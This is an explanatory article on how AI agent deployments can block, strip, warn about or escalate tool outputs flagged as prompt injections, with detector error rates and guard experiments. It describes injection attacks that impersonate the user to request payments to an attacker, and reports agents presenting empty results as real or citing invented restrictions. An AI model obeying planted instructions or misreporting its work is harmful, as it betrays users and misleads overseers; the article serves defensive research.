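# Blocking, removing, warning or escalating flagged tool output in AI agents: the trade-offs and how to measure them

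## What can a deployment do when a tool output is flagged?

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are functions that do things like search an inbox, read a file, open a web page or send a payment. The user makes a request, and the agent works on it in a loop. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another call or, if it has what it needs, replies to the user. A task can take from one or two turns of this loop to well over a dozen.

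Much of what tools return was written by strangers. Anyone can send an email to the inbox that an agent searches, and a marketplace seller can put any text into a product description. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in such content so that the agent will carry it out. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, attribute the weakness to the fact that a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no formal marker to distinguish instructions from data. The catalogue entry for the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a codebase for research on these attacks, uses the term agent hijacking for cases where the planted text leads the agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

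The planted text does not have to be subtle. The main attack that Debenedetti and colleagues use is a short note written to look like an important message from the user to the model, with both named. It contains a request to do one other thing before the original task, followed by a thank-you and the user's signature.

### Two places to intervene

A deployment can check tool output at either of two points in the loop. The earlier point is between the tool and the model, where a detector scores each output and flags any that scores above a threshold before the agent sees it. The detector is usually a small classifier but sometimes a full language model with a prompt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes the name "Tool-Result Boundary Gate" for this arrangement and counts four research prototypes that adopted it independently between April and July 2026. Part of the appeal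 is that the detector requires no change to the agent or the model behind it.

The later point is between the model and the tool, where an action gate examines each call the model proposes and decides whether it may run. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a check that developers can add to their agents, illustrates both points with a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo. If the agent proposes a weather lookup together with a transfer of 1,000 to an unknown recipient, the check stops the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. If the weather tool returns a temperature along with the user's bank balance, the check flags the output. That output contains no instruction. This check flags it because it doesn't match the user's request, whereas some other detectors look for text that reads like an order.

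Developers using Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude models, can create an action gate with a hook, which is a function they write that runs when the model proposes a tool call. The hook can allow the call, block it, change its arguments or add text to the conversation. In the documentation's example, the hook blocks any attempt to write to the type of file that usually holds passwords and keys.

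Screening tool output and gating actions fail in different ways. An action gate runs after the model has read the attacker's text, so it has to detect the harm from the action itself. This is easy when a bank transfer appears in the middle of a weather query, but much harder when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their attacked cases, the tools needed for the task are also enough to carry out the attack. Some attacks involve no suspicious call at all. For example, text in a hotel listing might persuade the agent to recommend that hotel, and the only damage is a bad answer. Screening the tool output could in principle catch this, if the detector flags the text.

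A flag settles nothing by itself. The detector supplies a score, and somebody has to decide in advance what the software does with it.

### Four responses to one banking task

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses an example from AgentDojo's simulated bank that helps compare the options. The user asks the agent to update a password and pay a bill. The agent calls the password tool, which returns "Password updated." The agent then opens the bill, finds the payee's account and the amount, and sends the money.

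Suppose first that the bill contains a planted instruction to send a payment to the attacker's account, and the detector correctly flags the file. Then suppose that the bill is clean, but the detector wrongly flags the tool output "Password updated." PIGuard, an openly available detector from 2025, makes this second mistake, giving the output a score of 1.00, the top of its scale. Liu measured the score by replaying the tool calls with no language model in the loop. The false alarm's effect on the task depends on how the deployment responds.

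**Block.** Blocking comes in three variants, and papers do not always say which one they mean.

The mildest option replaces the whole flagged output with a notice. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a check that runs after a tool can replace the output with a rejection message, and the agent then continues. With the poisoned bill, the attack fails because the agent never reads the instruction. But the payee's account number was in the same file, so the agent cannot pay the bill either and can only tell the user so. With the false alarm, the password has changed because the tool ran before the check, but the agent receives a notice instead of a confirmation. It cannot tell from the notice that the update succeeded, so it might reasonably try again, report a failure that did not happen, or go on to the bill.

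A second variant refuses one proposed call and lets the rest of the run continue. In this case, the agent reads the bill, including the planted text, and proposes a transfer to the attacker. The gate refuses the transfer, but the agent can still use the genuine payment details. The gate may not be able to distinguish the two transfers, because the user did ask for a payment. A deployment could also respond to a flagged output by refusing the next consequential call, but after the false alarm on the password reply, this would block the legitimate payment.

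The harshest variant ends the run. AgentDojo's detector defence works this way, and OpenAI's Agents SDK allows it through a "tripwire". With both the poisoned bill and the false alarm, the run stops with the password changed and the bill unpaid. The attacker gets no money from the poisoned bill, but the false alarm leaves the user in the same position even though there was no attack.

**Remove.** The deployment can delete the suspicious part of the output and pass on the rest. This requires locating the offending words, which a yes-or-no detector doesn't do. *No More, No Less* (2026) compares two methods that use a language model for this. In PromptArmor, a detector model reads each output, and a second model removes the flagged content only if the detector flags the output. SIC rewrites every output; in one setting, it replaces each instruction it finds with a placeholder and leaves the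 rest unchanged. PromptArmor uses less compute on clean traffic, but if its detector misses an injection, the agent receives the raw text.

If the planted lines are removed from the poisoned bill, the account number and amount remain and the agent can pay what the user owes, which it couldn't do if the whole file were withheld. A run in which the user's task succeeds and the attacker's goal does not is a secure completion. Removal can achieve this only if the genuine details are still in the file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a run on AgentDojo's bill-payment task in which the injection had replaced the information the agent needed, so deleting the injection would not have let the agent finish. A bill is also itself a request to pay someone, so a rewriter told to take out every instruction could plausibly take out that request too.

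When the flag is a false alarm, the outcome depends largely on the rewriter. If it finds no instruction in "Password updated." and returns the line intact, the mistake only adds one model call. If it deletes the line because the detector flagged it, the result is the same as a block.

The deployment can **warn** the agent by passing the output on unchanged with a notice to distrust it. Munirathinam lists this as "flag with metadata" among the policies a gate can apply. He also lists a form of sanitising that puts the content in quotation structure, which is closer to a warning than to removal if the quoting deletes nothing. AgentDojo's delimiter defence needs no detector because it applies a warning to every tool output. The software puts special marks around each output, and the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions to the model) includes a rule never to obey anything between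 them.

After a warning about the poisoned bill, the agent still sees both the genuine details and the attacker's instruction. It may pay the bill and ignore the instruction, which would be a secure completion. It may also send the attacker the money, because only the model's own judgement prevents it. Or it might refuse to act on any part of the document, in which case the warning has the same effect as a block. The false alarm seems less harmful. The agent reads "Password updated." with a warning that the text could be hostile, but the text contains no hostile instruction to follow. The remaining risk is that the agent disbelieves a true confirmation.

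A deployment can **escalate** a flagged output by pausing the run while a person decides what to do with it. OpenAI's guide to approvals describes a similar process for actions. When the model proposes a sensitive call, such as cancelling a customer's order, the call waits until someone approves or rejects it. Reviewing a flagged output is somewhat different because the person has to judge a piece of text rather than a specific action, such as a payment with a named recipient and an amount.

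An attentive person who is shown the poisoned bill would see the demand for a second payment and reject it. If the software only lets them accept or reject the whole file, rejecting it amounts to a block and the agent loses the real bill too, but if they can delete the planted lines, escalation becomes removal by hand. A person who is shown "Password updated." approves it, and the task continues after a short delay. Each interruption adds to the human-review load, the number of times a person has to decide. If nobody responds, the task stops, just as if the run had ended.

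The harm a false alarm does depends partly on how the deployment responds. Liu assumes that the deployment either drops a flagged output or stops to ask a human, and that flagging a benign output makes the user's task fail in both cases. This is a fair approximation when the run ends on a flag, but it is too pessimistic when a person answers promptly. It also doesn't describe removal or warning, which his study doesn't cover.

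### AgentDojo and the basic scores

Much of the evidence on these responses comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released in 2024. Its four simulated settings are a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which makes 144 attacked cases for the bank (16 tasks times 9 goals) and 629 across all four settings.

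For each task, the designers wrote the sequence of tool calls that solves it. The benchmark uses these sequences to place injections in data that the agent will read, and Liu later used them to collect harmless tool outputs without running an agent. Ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated applications to decide whether the user's task succeeded, and a separate check decides whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too.

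Three scores describe what happens to whole runs:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task; Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack had no side effects, which some later papers do not.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

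If the banking agent pays both the bill and the attacker, the run counts towards the attack success rate (ASR). Some definitions of utility under attack also count it, while others don't.

Two further scores describe the detector alone. The **false-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of benign items that it flags, and the **true-positive rate (TPR)** is the share of injected items that it flags. Anyone reporting either rate has to say whether an item is a tool output or a whole task, because a task contains several outputs and a small rate per output can mean a large rate per task. Raising the detection threshold lowers both rates, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more injections. Liu therefore reports TPR at the threshold that holds FPR to 1%. At their default settings, the detectors he tested flagged from none to over 90% of benign tool outputs.

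Switching from blocking to warning does not change a detector's FPR or TPR, but it can change all three run-level scores. Comparing responses therefore requires measurements from complete agent runs.

AgentDojo's original model scores are out of date. GPT-4o, the model that the paper studies most closely, completed 69% of tasks with no attack present and 50% under attack, and it carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of attacked runs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute has since extended the benchmark for a joint red-teaming exercise (a trial in which testers play the attacker) with its British counterpart, according to UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page, and version 1.2.2 has 35 attacker goals instead of 27. On that version, *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 7.7% for Gemma-4 and 26% for gpt-oss. Both models had instructions not to obey orders inside tool outputs, so the drop from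 GPT-4o's figure does not reliably measure progress. Scores from different versions, or from runs with different standing instructions, should not be ranked together.

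## How many ordinary tasks do false alarms put at risk?

A detector scores each tool output separately, but a user needs the whole task to get through. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and a task produces k of them. If the errors are independent, one output passes with probability 1 − f and all k pass with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

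1 − (1 − f)^k

This predicts the blocked-task rate, the share of harmless tasks in which the detector flags at least one output. When k × f is small, the rate is close to k × f, so a task that is twice as long is about twice as likely to be falsely flagged.

| False-positive rate per output | 3.5 outputs per task | 10 outputs | 20 outputs | 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
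| 1% | 3.5% | 9.6% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 16% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 30% | 71% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% per output puts nearly a fifth of 20-output tasks at risk. Keeping false alarms to 5% of such tasks would require a rate of about 0.26%, or one false alarm in roughly 390 outputs.

The blocked-task rate is the share of tasks with at least one false alarm, whether or not those tasks fail. Some papers also use "false-positive rate" for this task-level figure. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents, counts a safe run as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any step. If tasks average 3.5 outputs, a 10% rate by that definition is about 3% per output.

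### Checking the formula against replayed tasks

Liu's October 2026 study reports both rates for the same outputs, so we can test the formula. He replayed AgentDojo's correct tool calls, which produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task.

ProtectAI v2, an open detector from 2024, flagged 30.1% of these outputs. The formula predicts that this would block about 71% of tasks, and the measured figure was 69.1%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, which the formula predicts would block about 70% of tasks, but the measured figure was only 59.8%.

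The difference comes from how the false alarms were spread across tasks. ProtectAI v2 raised 102 false alarms in 67 tasks, while PIGuard raised 100 in 58. Prompt Guard 1, a 2024 detector from Meta, had even more clustered errors, with 108 false alarms in 52 tasks. That is 53.6% of tasks, compared with a predicted 74%. Clustering is plausible when a detector reacts to a record's format, because a task often retrieves several records of the same kind. Variation in task length also makes a formula based on the average length predict slightly too high a rate, but it can't explain the differences between the detectors because all three were tested on the same tasks.

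False alarms can also fall in more tasks than chance would predict. The older ProtectAI v1 raised 12 false alarms, each in a different task, so it affected 12.4% of tasks, slightly more than the 11.7% the formula predicted. The formula is good enough for a first estimate, but a team that can replay its own tasks should count the blocked ones directly.

Even a direct count from replays may be too low for live use. A replay takes only the correct steps, but a live agent that searches twice or opens the wrong file reads more outputs, and each extra output could trigger a false alarm.

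### What sets off the false alarms

Liu tested fifteen detectors, released between 2023 and 2026, on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. Replaying τ-bench gave another 1,533 harmless outputs from 675 tasks. At the detectors' default thresholds, false-positive rates reached 78.5% on AgentDojo and 93.1% on τ-bench. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. Its last three columns give the share of injected outputs each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless outputs. These columns include results on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

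| Detector | AgentDojo outputs wrongly flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs wrongly flagged | Caught at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | Caught at 1% FPR, τ-bench | Caught at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
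| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means identical orderings and about 0 means unrelated ones. False alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench's outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of general text and under 1% of tool outputs on both benchmarks.

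Formatting causes many of these false alarms. AgentDojo returns records in YAML, a plain-text format that puts a key such as "sender:" before each value. When Liu removed the keys and gave PIGuard only the values, its false-positive rate on one set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about the same share of injections. Sheltron accepts a label for the text's source, and changing that label from "other" to "tool_result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both changes are easy to make. But adding information can also increase false alarms. When Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, a use its documentation doesn't describe, the τ-bench rate rose to 69.7%.

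A detector with a zero in the table may still raise false alarms. If it flags none of 339 outputs, its true rate could be as high as about 0.9% at the usual 95% confidence, even if every output counts as an independent test. At that rate, about 16% of 20-output tasks would contain a false alarm.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A low false-positive rate means little unless the detector also catches attacks, because a detector that never flags anything has no false alarms. Measuring how many attacks it catches requires reliable labels for the injected outputs. Liu planted attacks in each task's data, repeated the same tool calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. He had first searched for the attack text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats a record, so the search labelled every output that carried the benchmark's main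 attack as harmless. Those labels would have counted correct detections as false alarms.

PIGuard's detection rate depends heavily on its threshold. At the default setting, it caught 73.1% of injected AgentDojo outputs but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. When its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 2.1% of the injected outputs. The 73.1% figure alone would therefore mislead a buyer about how well the detector works.

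Detection rankings also did not carry over between benchmarks. PIGuard came first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo, and the rank correlation between those two benchmarks was 0.01. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, Prismor and Sheltron swapped places, and the rank correlation was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with fifteen detectors.

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs that look like their training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, but none of the attack strings in his BIPIA test. It also includes 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the wording gave no advantage once the surrounding text changed. Horizon-Labs,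 the leader on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and its training data had no detectable overlap with either benchmark.

The explanation fits, but it is based on two detectors, the only ones that publish enough to audit. The audits could detect only verbatim copies, and the "unseen" side of the PIGuard comparison contains just nine attacks.

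The 82.2% for Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo is also favourable, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs on which he then measured the result, whereas a deployment has to set it in advance. With 585 harmless outputs in that test, the 1% threshold depends on about six of them. For one of two general-purpose language models he tried as judges, a few high-scoring harmless outputs widened the 95% interval to 27–75%. The attacks were static, and all of those in AgentDojo asked for an action. PIGuard caught 93% of BIPIA's requests for an unrelated, harmless task, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

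A 1% limit on false alarms may be too loose. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 0.1%, on the grounds that harmless traffic usually far outweighs attacks. At that limit, its detector caught 65.3% of injections, while Meta's PromptGuard, the best earlier detector, caught 9.4%. The benchmark leaves out tool calls, so neither figure applies directly to an agent.

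### Tests for over-defence

Researchers call it over-defence when a detector flags harmless text because it resembles an attack. The best-known test for this is NotInject, introduced in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). Li and Liu (Xiaogeng Liu, not the author of the replay study) found words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore". A language model then wrote harmless sentences around these words, and people checked them. The set has 339 sentences, coincidentally the same number as the AgentDojo outputs, divided equally into groups with one, two and three trigger words.

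The original Prompt Guard wrongly flagged over 99% of the sentences, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%. Li and Liu trained InjecGuard to avoid this shortcut, and it flagged 12.7%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged only one sentence but caught just 28% of attacks in Li and Liu's other tests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own LLaDA-Guard, while the rate for another model, Granite, rises from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three.

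A detector with a good NotInject score can still raise many false alarms in an agent. InjecGuard gives the same scores as PIGuard on every input that the replay study tried, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. The output "Password updated." does not mention ignoring anything, so training that corrects a detector's response to trigger words evidently leaves other mistakes in place.

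*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar limit using real text instead of invented sentences. Its test includes 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble attacks, of which 872 come from public collections and 600 were specially written. One detector had an F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct) above 0.98 on the standard test, but still flagged about a third of the public prompts. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts, but many remained on the public ones. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained could reach, at any threshold, both an F1 of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts.

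Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke mistakes, so the rates are useful for finding weaknesses but do not estimate how often mistakes would occur in deployment. Estimating the blocked-task rate requires a sample of the agent's own tool outputs.

### How many flags are real?

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 tool output in 1,000 contains an injection. Suppose also that the detector catches 82% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, which is roughly the Horizon-Labs result on AgentDojo. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 contain injections, and the detector catches 82 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. About 8% of the 1,081 flagged outputs therefore contain injections, and a person reviewing them would dismiss about twelve for every attack found.

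In general, if π is the share of outputs that are injected, the share of flags that are real (called precision) is:

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In a test set that is half attacks, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. At an injection rate of 1 in 1,000, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 82% of injections would raise precision from 8% to 45%. Catching every injection at the old false-positive rate would raise it only to 9%.

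Published tests seldom match conditions where attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine an agent's record of tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then calculated how many alerts would be real if 2% of sessions had been hijacked. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. At its working threshold, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. This share, called precision, would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard cases that are easily mistaken for attacks.

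Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, a released prompt for having a language model check whether each action serves the user's request, on recorded AgentDojo sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, 9.6% of alerts would be real with Llama 3.3 as the model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be real, almost entirely because false alarms fell from 17.3% to 3.8% of harmless sessions. These figures are for whole, finished sessions and count only successful hijacks as attacks, so they are not interchangeable with rates per tool output.

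### How common are injections?

The 1 in 1,000 figure above is illustrative, and few measurements of the real rate exist. In April 2026, Google published results from a search of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Its team matched known attack phrases, used a Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and then checked results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often research papers or articles about prompt injection. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts from which to calculate prevalence.

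For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. Of these, 12,075 proved on review to be real injections, on 9,676 pages. That is about 1 page in 124,000. At that rate, the detector in the example would raise around 1,500 false alarms for each injection it caught.

The phrase search did far better. Nearly half of the pages it matched held a real injection, because it wrongly matched only about 9 harmless pages per million. But it finds only attacks that use the listed phrases, so the figure of 8 injected pages per million is a minimum.

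Most of the injections it found were also fairly mild. Site operators had planted 81% of them, and the most common template across the full dataset is an instruction to return random numbers. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, so successful hijacks would be rarer than planted instructions.

An agent does not read a random sample of web pages, so the share of its inputs that contain injections may differ from the rate in a web crawl. All the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl came from 285 hosts, including platforms where outsiders post job advertisements. An agent that screens those advertisements could encounter injections regularly, while one that reads a company's internal records might never see any. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, and neither study covers private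 inboxes, where an attacker can send text directly to a chosen target. Operators can estimate what share of their flags are real by checking a sample by hand. To estimate how common injections are, they also need to check some of the outputs that the detector passed. If injections are as rare as 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 outputs would contain about three.

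## What does blocking cost the user's task?

The blocked-task rate measures how often a detector interrupts harmless work, but the damage from each interruption depends on what the block removes. Blocking can also harm the task when the flag is correct, because the user often needs the document that carries the attack.

### Withholding a poisoned document

The simplest block withholds the flagged output and puts a refusal in its place. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tested this on 165 documents, each containing an attack and three project facts the user had asked for. A detector scored each document. If the score reached 0.5, the software returned a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the agent read the document and answered. One of the four agents ran on a small Qwen model, and the other three ran on cybersecurity models of increasing size.

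| Agent's model | Documents blocked | Extra tool requests without guard | Extra tool requests with guard | Tasks completed without guard | Tasks completed with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21 | 0 | 0 | 165 | 144 |
| alias3-micro (4B) | 21 | 29 | 26 | 136 | 118 |
| alias3-mini (30B) | 145 | 11 | 3 | 154 | 17 |
| alias3-max (800B) | 21 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 122 |

Without the guard, the Qwen agent ignored every attack and found the facts in all 165 documents. Adding the guard made it no safer, and it failed exactly the 21 tasks whose documents the detector flagged.

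Task completion fell most with the detector that caught the most attacks. It flagged 145 of the 165 documents for the alias3-mini agent, which completed 137 fewer tasks and made eight fewer extra tool requests. Those eight may not all have been hijacks, because the count includes harmless commands and none of the requested calls ran. When an agent can already resist most attacks, a more sensitive detector makes this kind of block lose more of the user's tasks.

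Every document in this test contained both an attack and facts the user needed, so the losses are close to a worst case. Withholding a poisoned email that is unrelated to the task does not affect the task.

### Withholding it silently

An agent that receives a refusal can tell that something is missing. Returning an empty result instead reveals less to an attacker who is probing the detector, but the agent may believe that the tool found nothing.

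Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, studied how agents react to tools that fail without reporting an error. The tools simulated business systems such as a customer database and a payments ledger. Each call returned a success code with one of four defects: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code, or a record containing only an ID. Singh tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models on 30 routine requests and obtained 396 usable runs.

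In 56.6% of these runs, the agent presented the defective output as a real result, for instance by telling the user that no profile data was available for a customer. In 43.2%, it acknowledged that the lookup had failed. The agent gave a made-up restriction as the reason in only one run.

Singh calls the first group fabrication. That seems harsh for the empty lists, since a working database also returns an empty list when no records match. But this ambiguity makes silent withholding risky. If the software in the banking example replaced the poisoned bill with an empty result, the agent could tell the user that there was nothing to pay, and the user would probably do nothing. If the agent instead said that the bill had been withheld, the user could open it themselves.

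Agents blamed safety rules more often when Singh added an instruction to protect privacy and data security. This happened in 15 of 380 runs, nine of which involved medical records. It matters less when a deployment has actually blocked something, because the agent would be right that a safety measure was responsible, even if it named the wrong one.

The form of the failure also mattered. Null values produced the most honest answers. Unfamiliar error codes made the Llama models retry repeatedly, and accounted for 37 of the 84 runs that Singh had to discard. A bare code is therefore a poor substitute for a written notice that tells the agent that a security check withheld the content, whether the tool's action went through, and whether trying again could help. In the password example, knowing that the change went through would stop the agent from changing the password twice.

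Singh simulated broken tools instead of blocked outputs and tested models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But even a current agent can't reliably tell a withheld record from a missing one if the two look identical.

### Ending the run or letting the agent continue

A deployment that checks an agent's actions can end the run at the first suspicious tool call, or it can reject the call and let the agent try something else. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison of the two approaches in *ToolSafe*. They trained a guard model, TS-Guard, to check each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the history of the run and the proposed call. It then writes a short analysis and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and how safe the call is.

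One arm of the experiment places TS-Guard inside LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system that ends the run when it detects an attack. In the other arm, called TS-Flow, the software passes TS-Guard's output to the agent so the agent can change its plan. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the share of user tasks completed under attack. The Agent Security Bench (ASB) figures are for attacks planted in tool outputs.

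| Agent and benchmark | No defence | Run ended | Feedback returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.16% / 26.87% | 0.95% / 20.79% | 1.16% / 42.78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.59% / 42.57% | 1.05% / 36.46% | 1.79% / 42.72% |
| GPT-4o, ASB | 80.00% / 48.00% | 5.50% / 46.63% | 6.19% / 49.01% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB | 86.50% / 52.25% | 6.50% / 50.00% | 7.00% / 58.12% |

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, returning feedback doubled the number of completed tasks and changed the attack success rate by only 0.21 percentage points. That would be about one run in the 629 attacked cases of AgentDojo's first version.

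Feedback also beat having no defence at all, by 16 points. A hijacked agent spends its effort on the attacker's errand, and turning down that errand leaves it free to finish the user's. The average GPT-4o run fell from 6.37 steps to 3.79. Attackers hijacked the Qwen agent much less often, so it had less to regain, and its utility with feedback was about the same as with no defence. (Mou and colleagues report that utility as 42.72% in one table and 41.72% in another, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

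Ending the run did much less harm to the user's task on ASB, where GPT-4o's score fell by less than two points. One plausible reason is that the attack arrives in the output of a tool that the user's task called for, so some of the useful work may already be done when the run stops.

The two arms differ in more than the response. LlamaFirewall also runs Prompt Guard 2, the Meta detector from Liu's replay study, as an input filter, which gives it two ways to stop a run, while TS-Flow has one. Mou and colleagues do not separate the runs that each component ended. Their undefended GPT-4o agent also completed only 27% of tasks under attack, compared with 50% for GPT-4o in the original AgentDojo study, so the way they built the agent may explain part of the gain. The direction of the result is easier to trust, because an agent can make no further progress on a task once its run has ended.

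### What the agent needs to be told

Mou and colleagues also tested how much explanation the feedback needs. They gave the Qwen agent either TS-Guard's full output or just its safety rating for the call. On ASB, with the full output, ASR was 7.00% and the agent completed 58.12% of tasks. With the rating alone, ASR was 26.04% and the agent completed 52.45% of tasks, almost the same as with no defence.

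The gap in ASR shows that TS-Flow, like a warning, depends partly on how the agent responds. It adds feedback to the text the agent reads, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to incorporate it. TS-Flow also lengthened the agent's context, by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen.

A stricter gate may work without such detailed feedback. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that blocks an unsafe call and asks the agent to reconsider, but doesn't show the agent its reasoning. With a newer agent, Qwen3.6-35B, the guard cut ASR on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 89.7% to 90.7%. The guard and the agent both differ from those in the ToolSafe experiment, so we can't tell which made the explanation unnecessary.

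The same guard reduced utility more on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are legitimate and useful. Utility fell from 73.3% to 66.7%, while ASR fell from 21.2% to 9.3%. Refusing single calls works best when everything the agent should do can be traced to the user's request, and it becomes harder when the user has, in effect, asked the agent to follow someone else's instructions.

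### A guard that can ask for a revised plan

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, build the choice between stopping and continuing into the guard. Their model, Tri-Guard, gives one of three decisions on each planned action:

- *Proceed* lets the action run.
- *Update* sends the agent an explanation and asks for a new plan, which the guard checks again.
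- *Refuse* ends the task with a refusal. Sun and colleagues intend it for requests that are harmful in themselves.

When Tri-Guard requires an update, the agent gets up to three attempts before the run ends. In the indirect-injection tests, 567 of 6,220 checks led to an update request. One further revision resolved 88.9% of these, and 3.7% reached the limit.

Across four agent models on ASB, Tri-Guard reduced the average attack success rate from 68.95% to 7.80% and raised task completion from 41.53% to 72.68%. The guard learned to use its middle option, asking for an update, only through training on examples of partly compromised runs. When Sun and colleagues put the untrained base model in the same role, the attack success rate was lower, at 5.40%, but the agents completed just 26.53% of tasks because the guard mostly refused.

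Sun and colleagues also tested ToolSafe and got much less favourable results than its developers did. With Kimi-2.5 as the agent, task completion on ASB's indirect attacks was 57.72% with no guard, 10.05% with ToolSafe and 75.14% with Tri-Guard. But ToolSafe allowed fewer attacks, 2.89% against 7.70% for Tri-Guard.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the feedback. Sun and colleagues describe ToolSafe's message as a generic hint to try safer tool calls, while Mou and colleagues describe sending the guard's full analysis. But even returning only the guard's rating did not reduce utility in the original experiment, so the difference in feedback can't explain a fall to 10%. The two experiments also used different agents, and Sun and colleagues adapted the benchmark, used only two of its five attack templates, and were testing a competitor to their own system. Until an independent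 group repeats the comparison, it's safer to conclude that returning feedback can preserve the user's task than to expect it to do so with every agent.

### What false alarms cost when nobody is attacking

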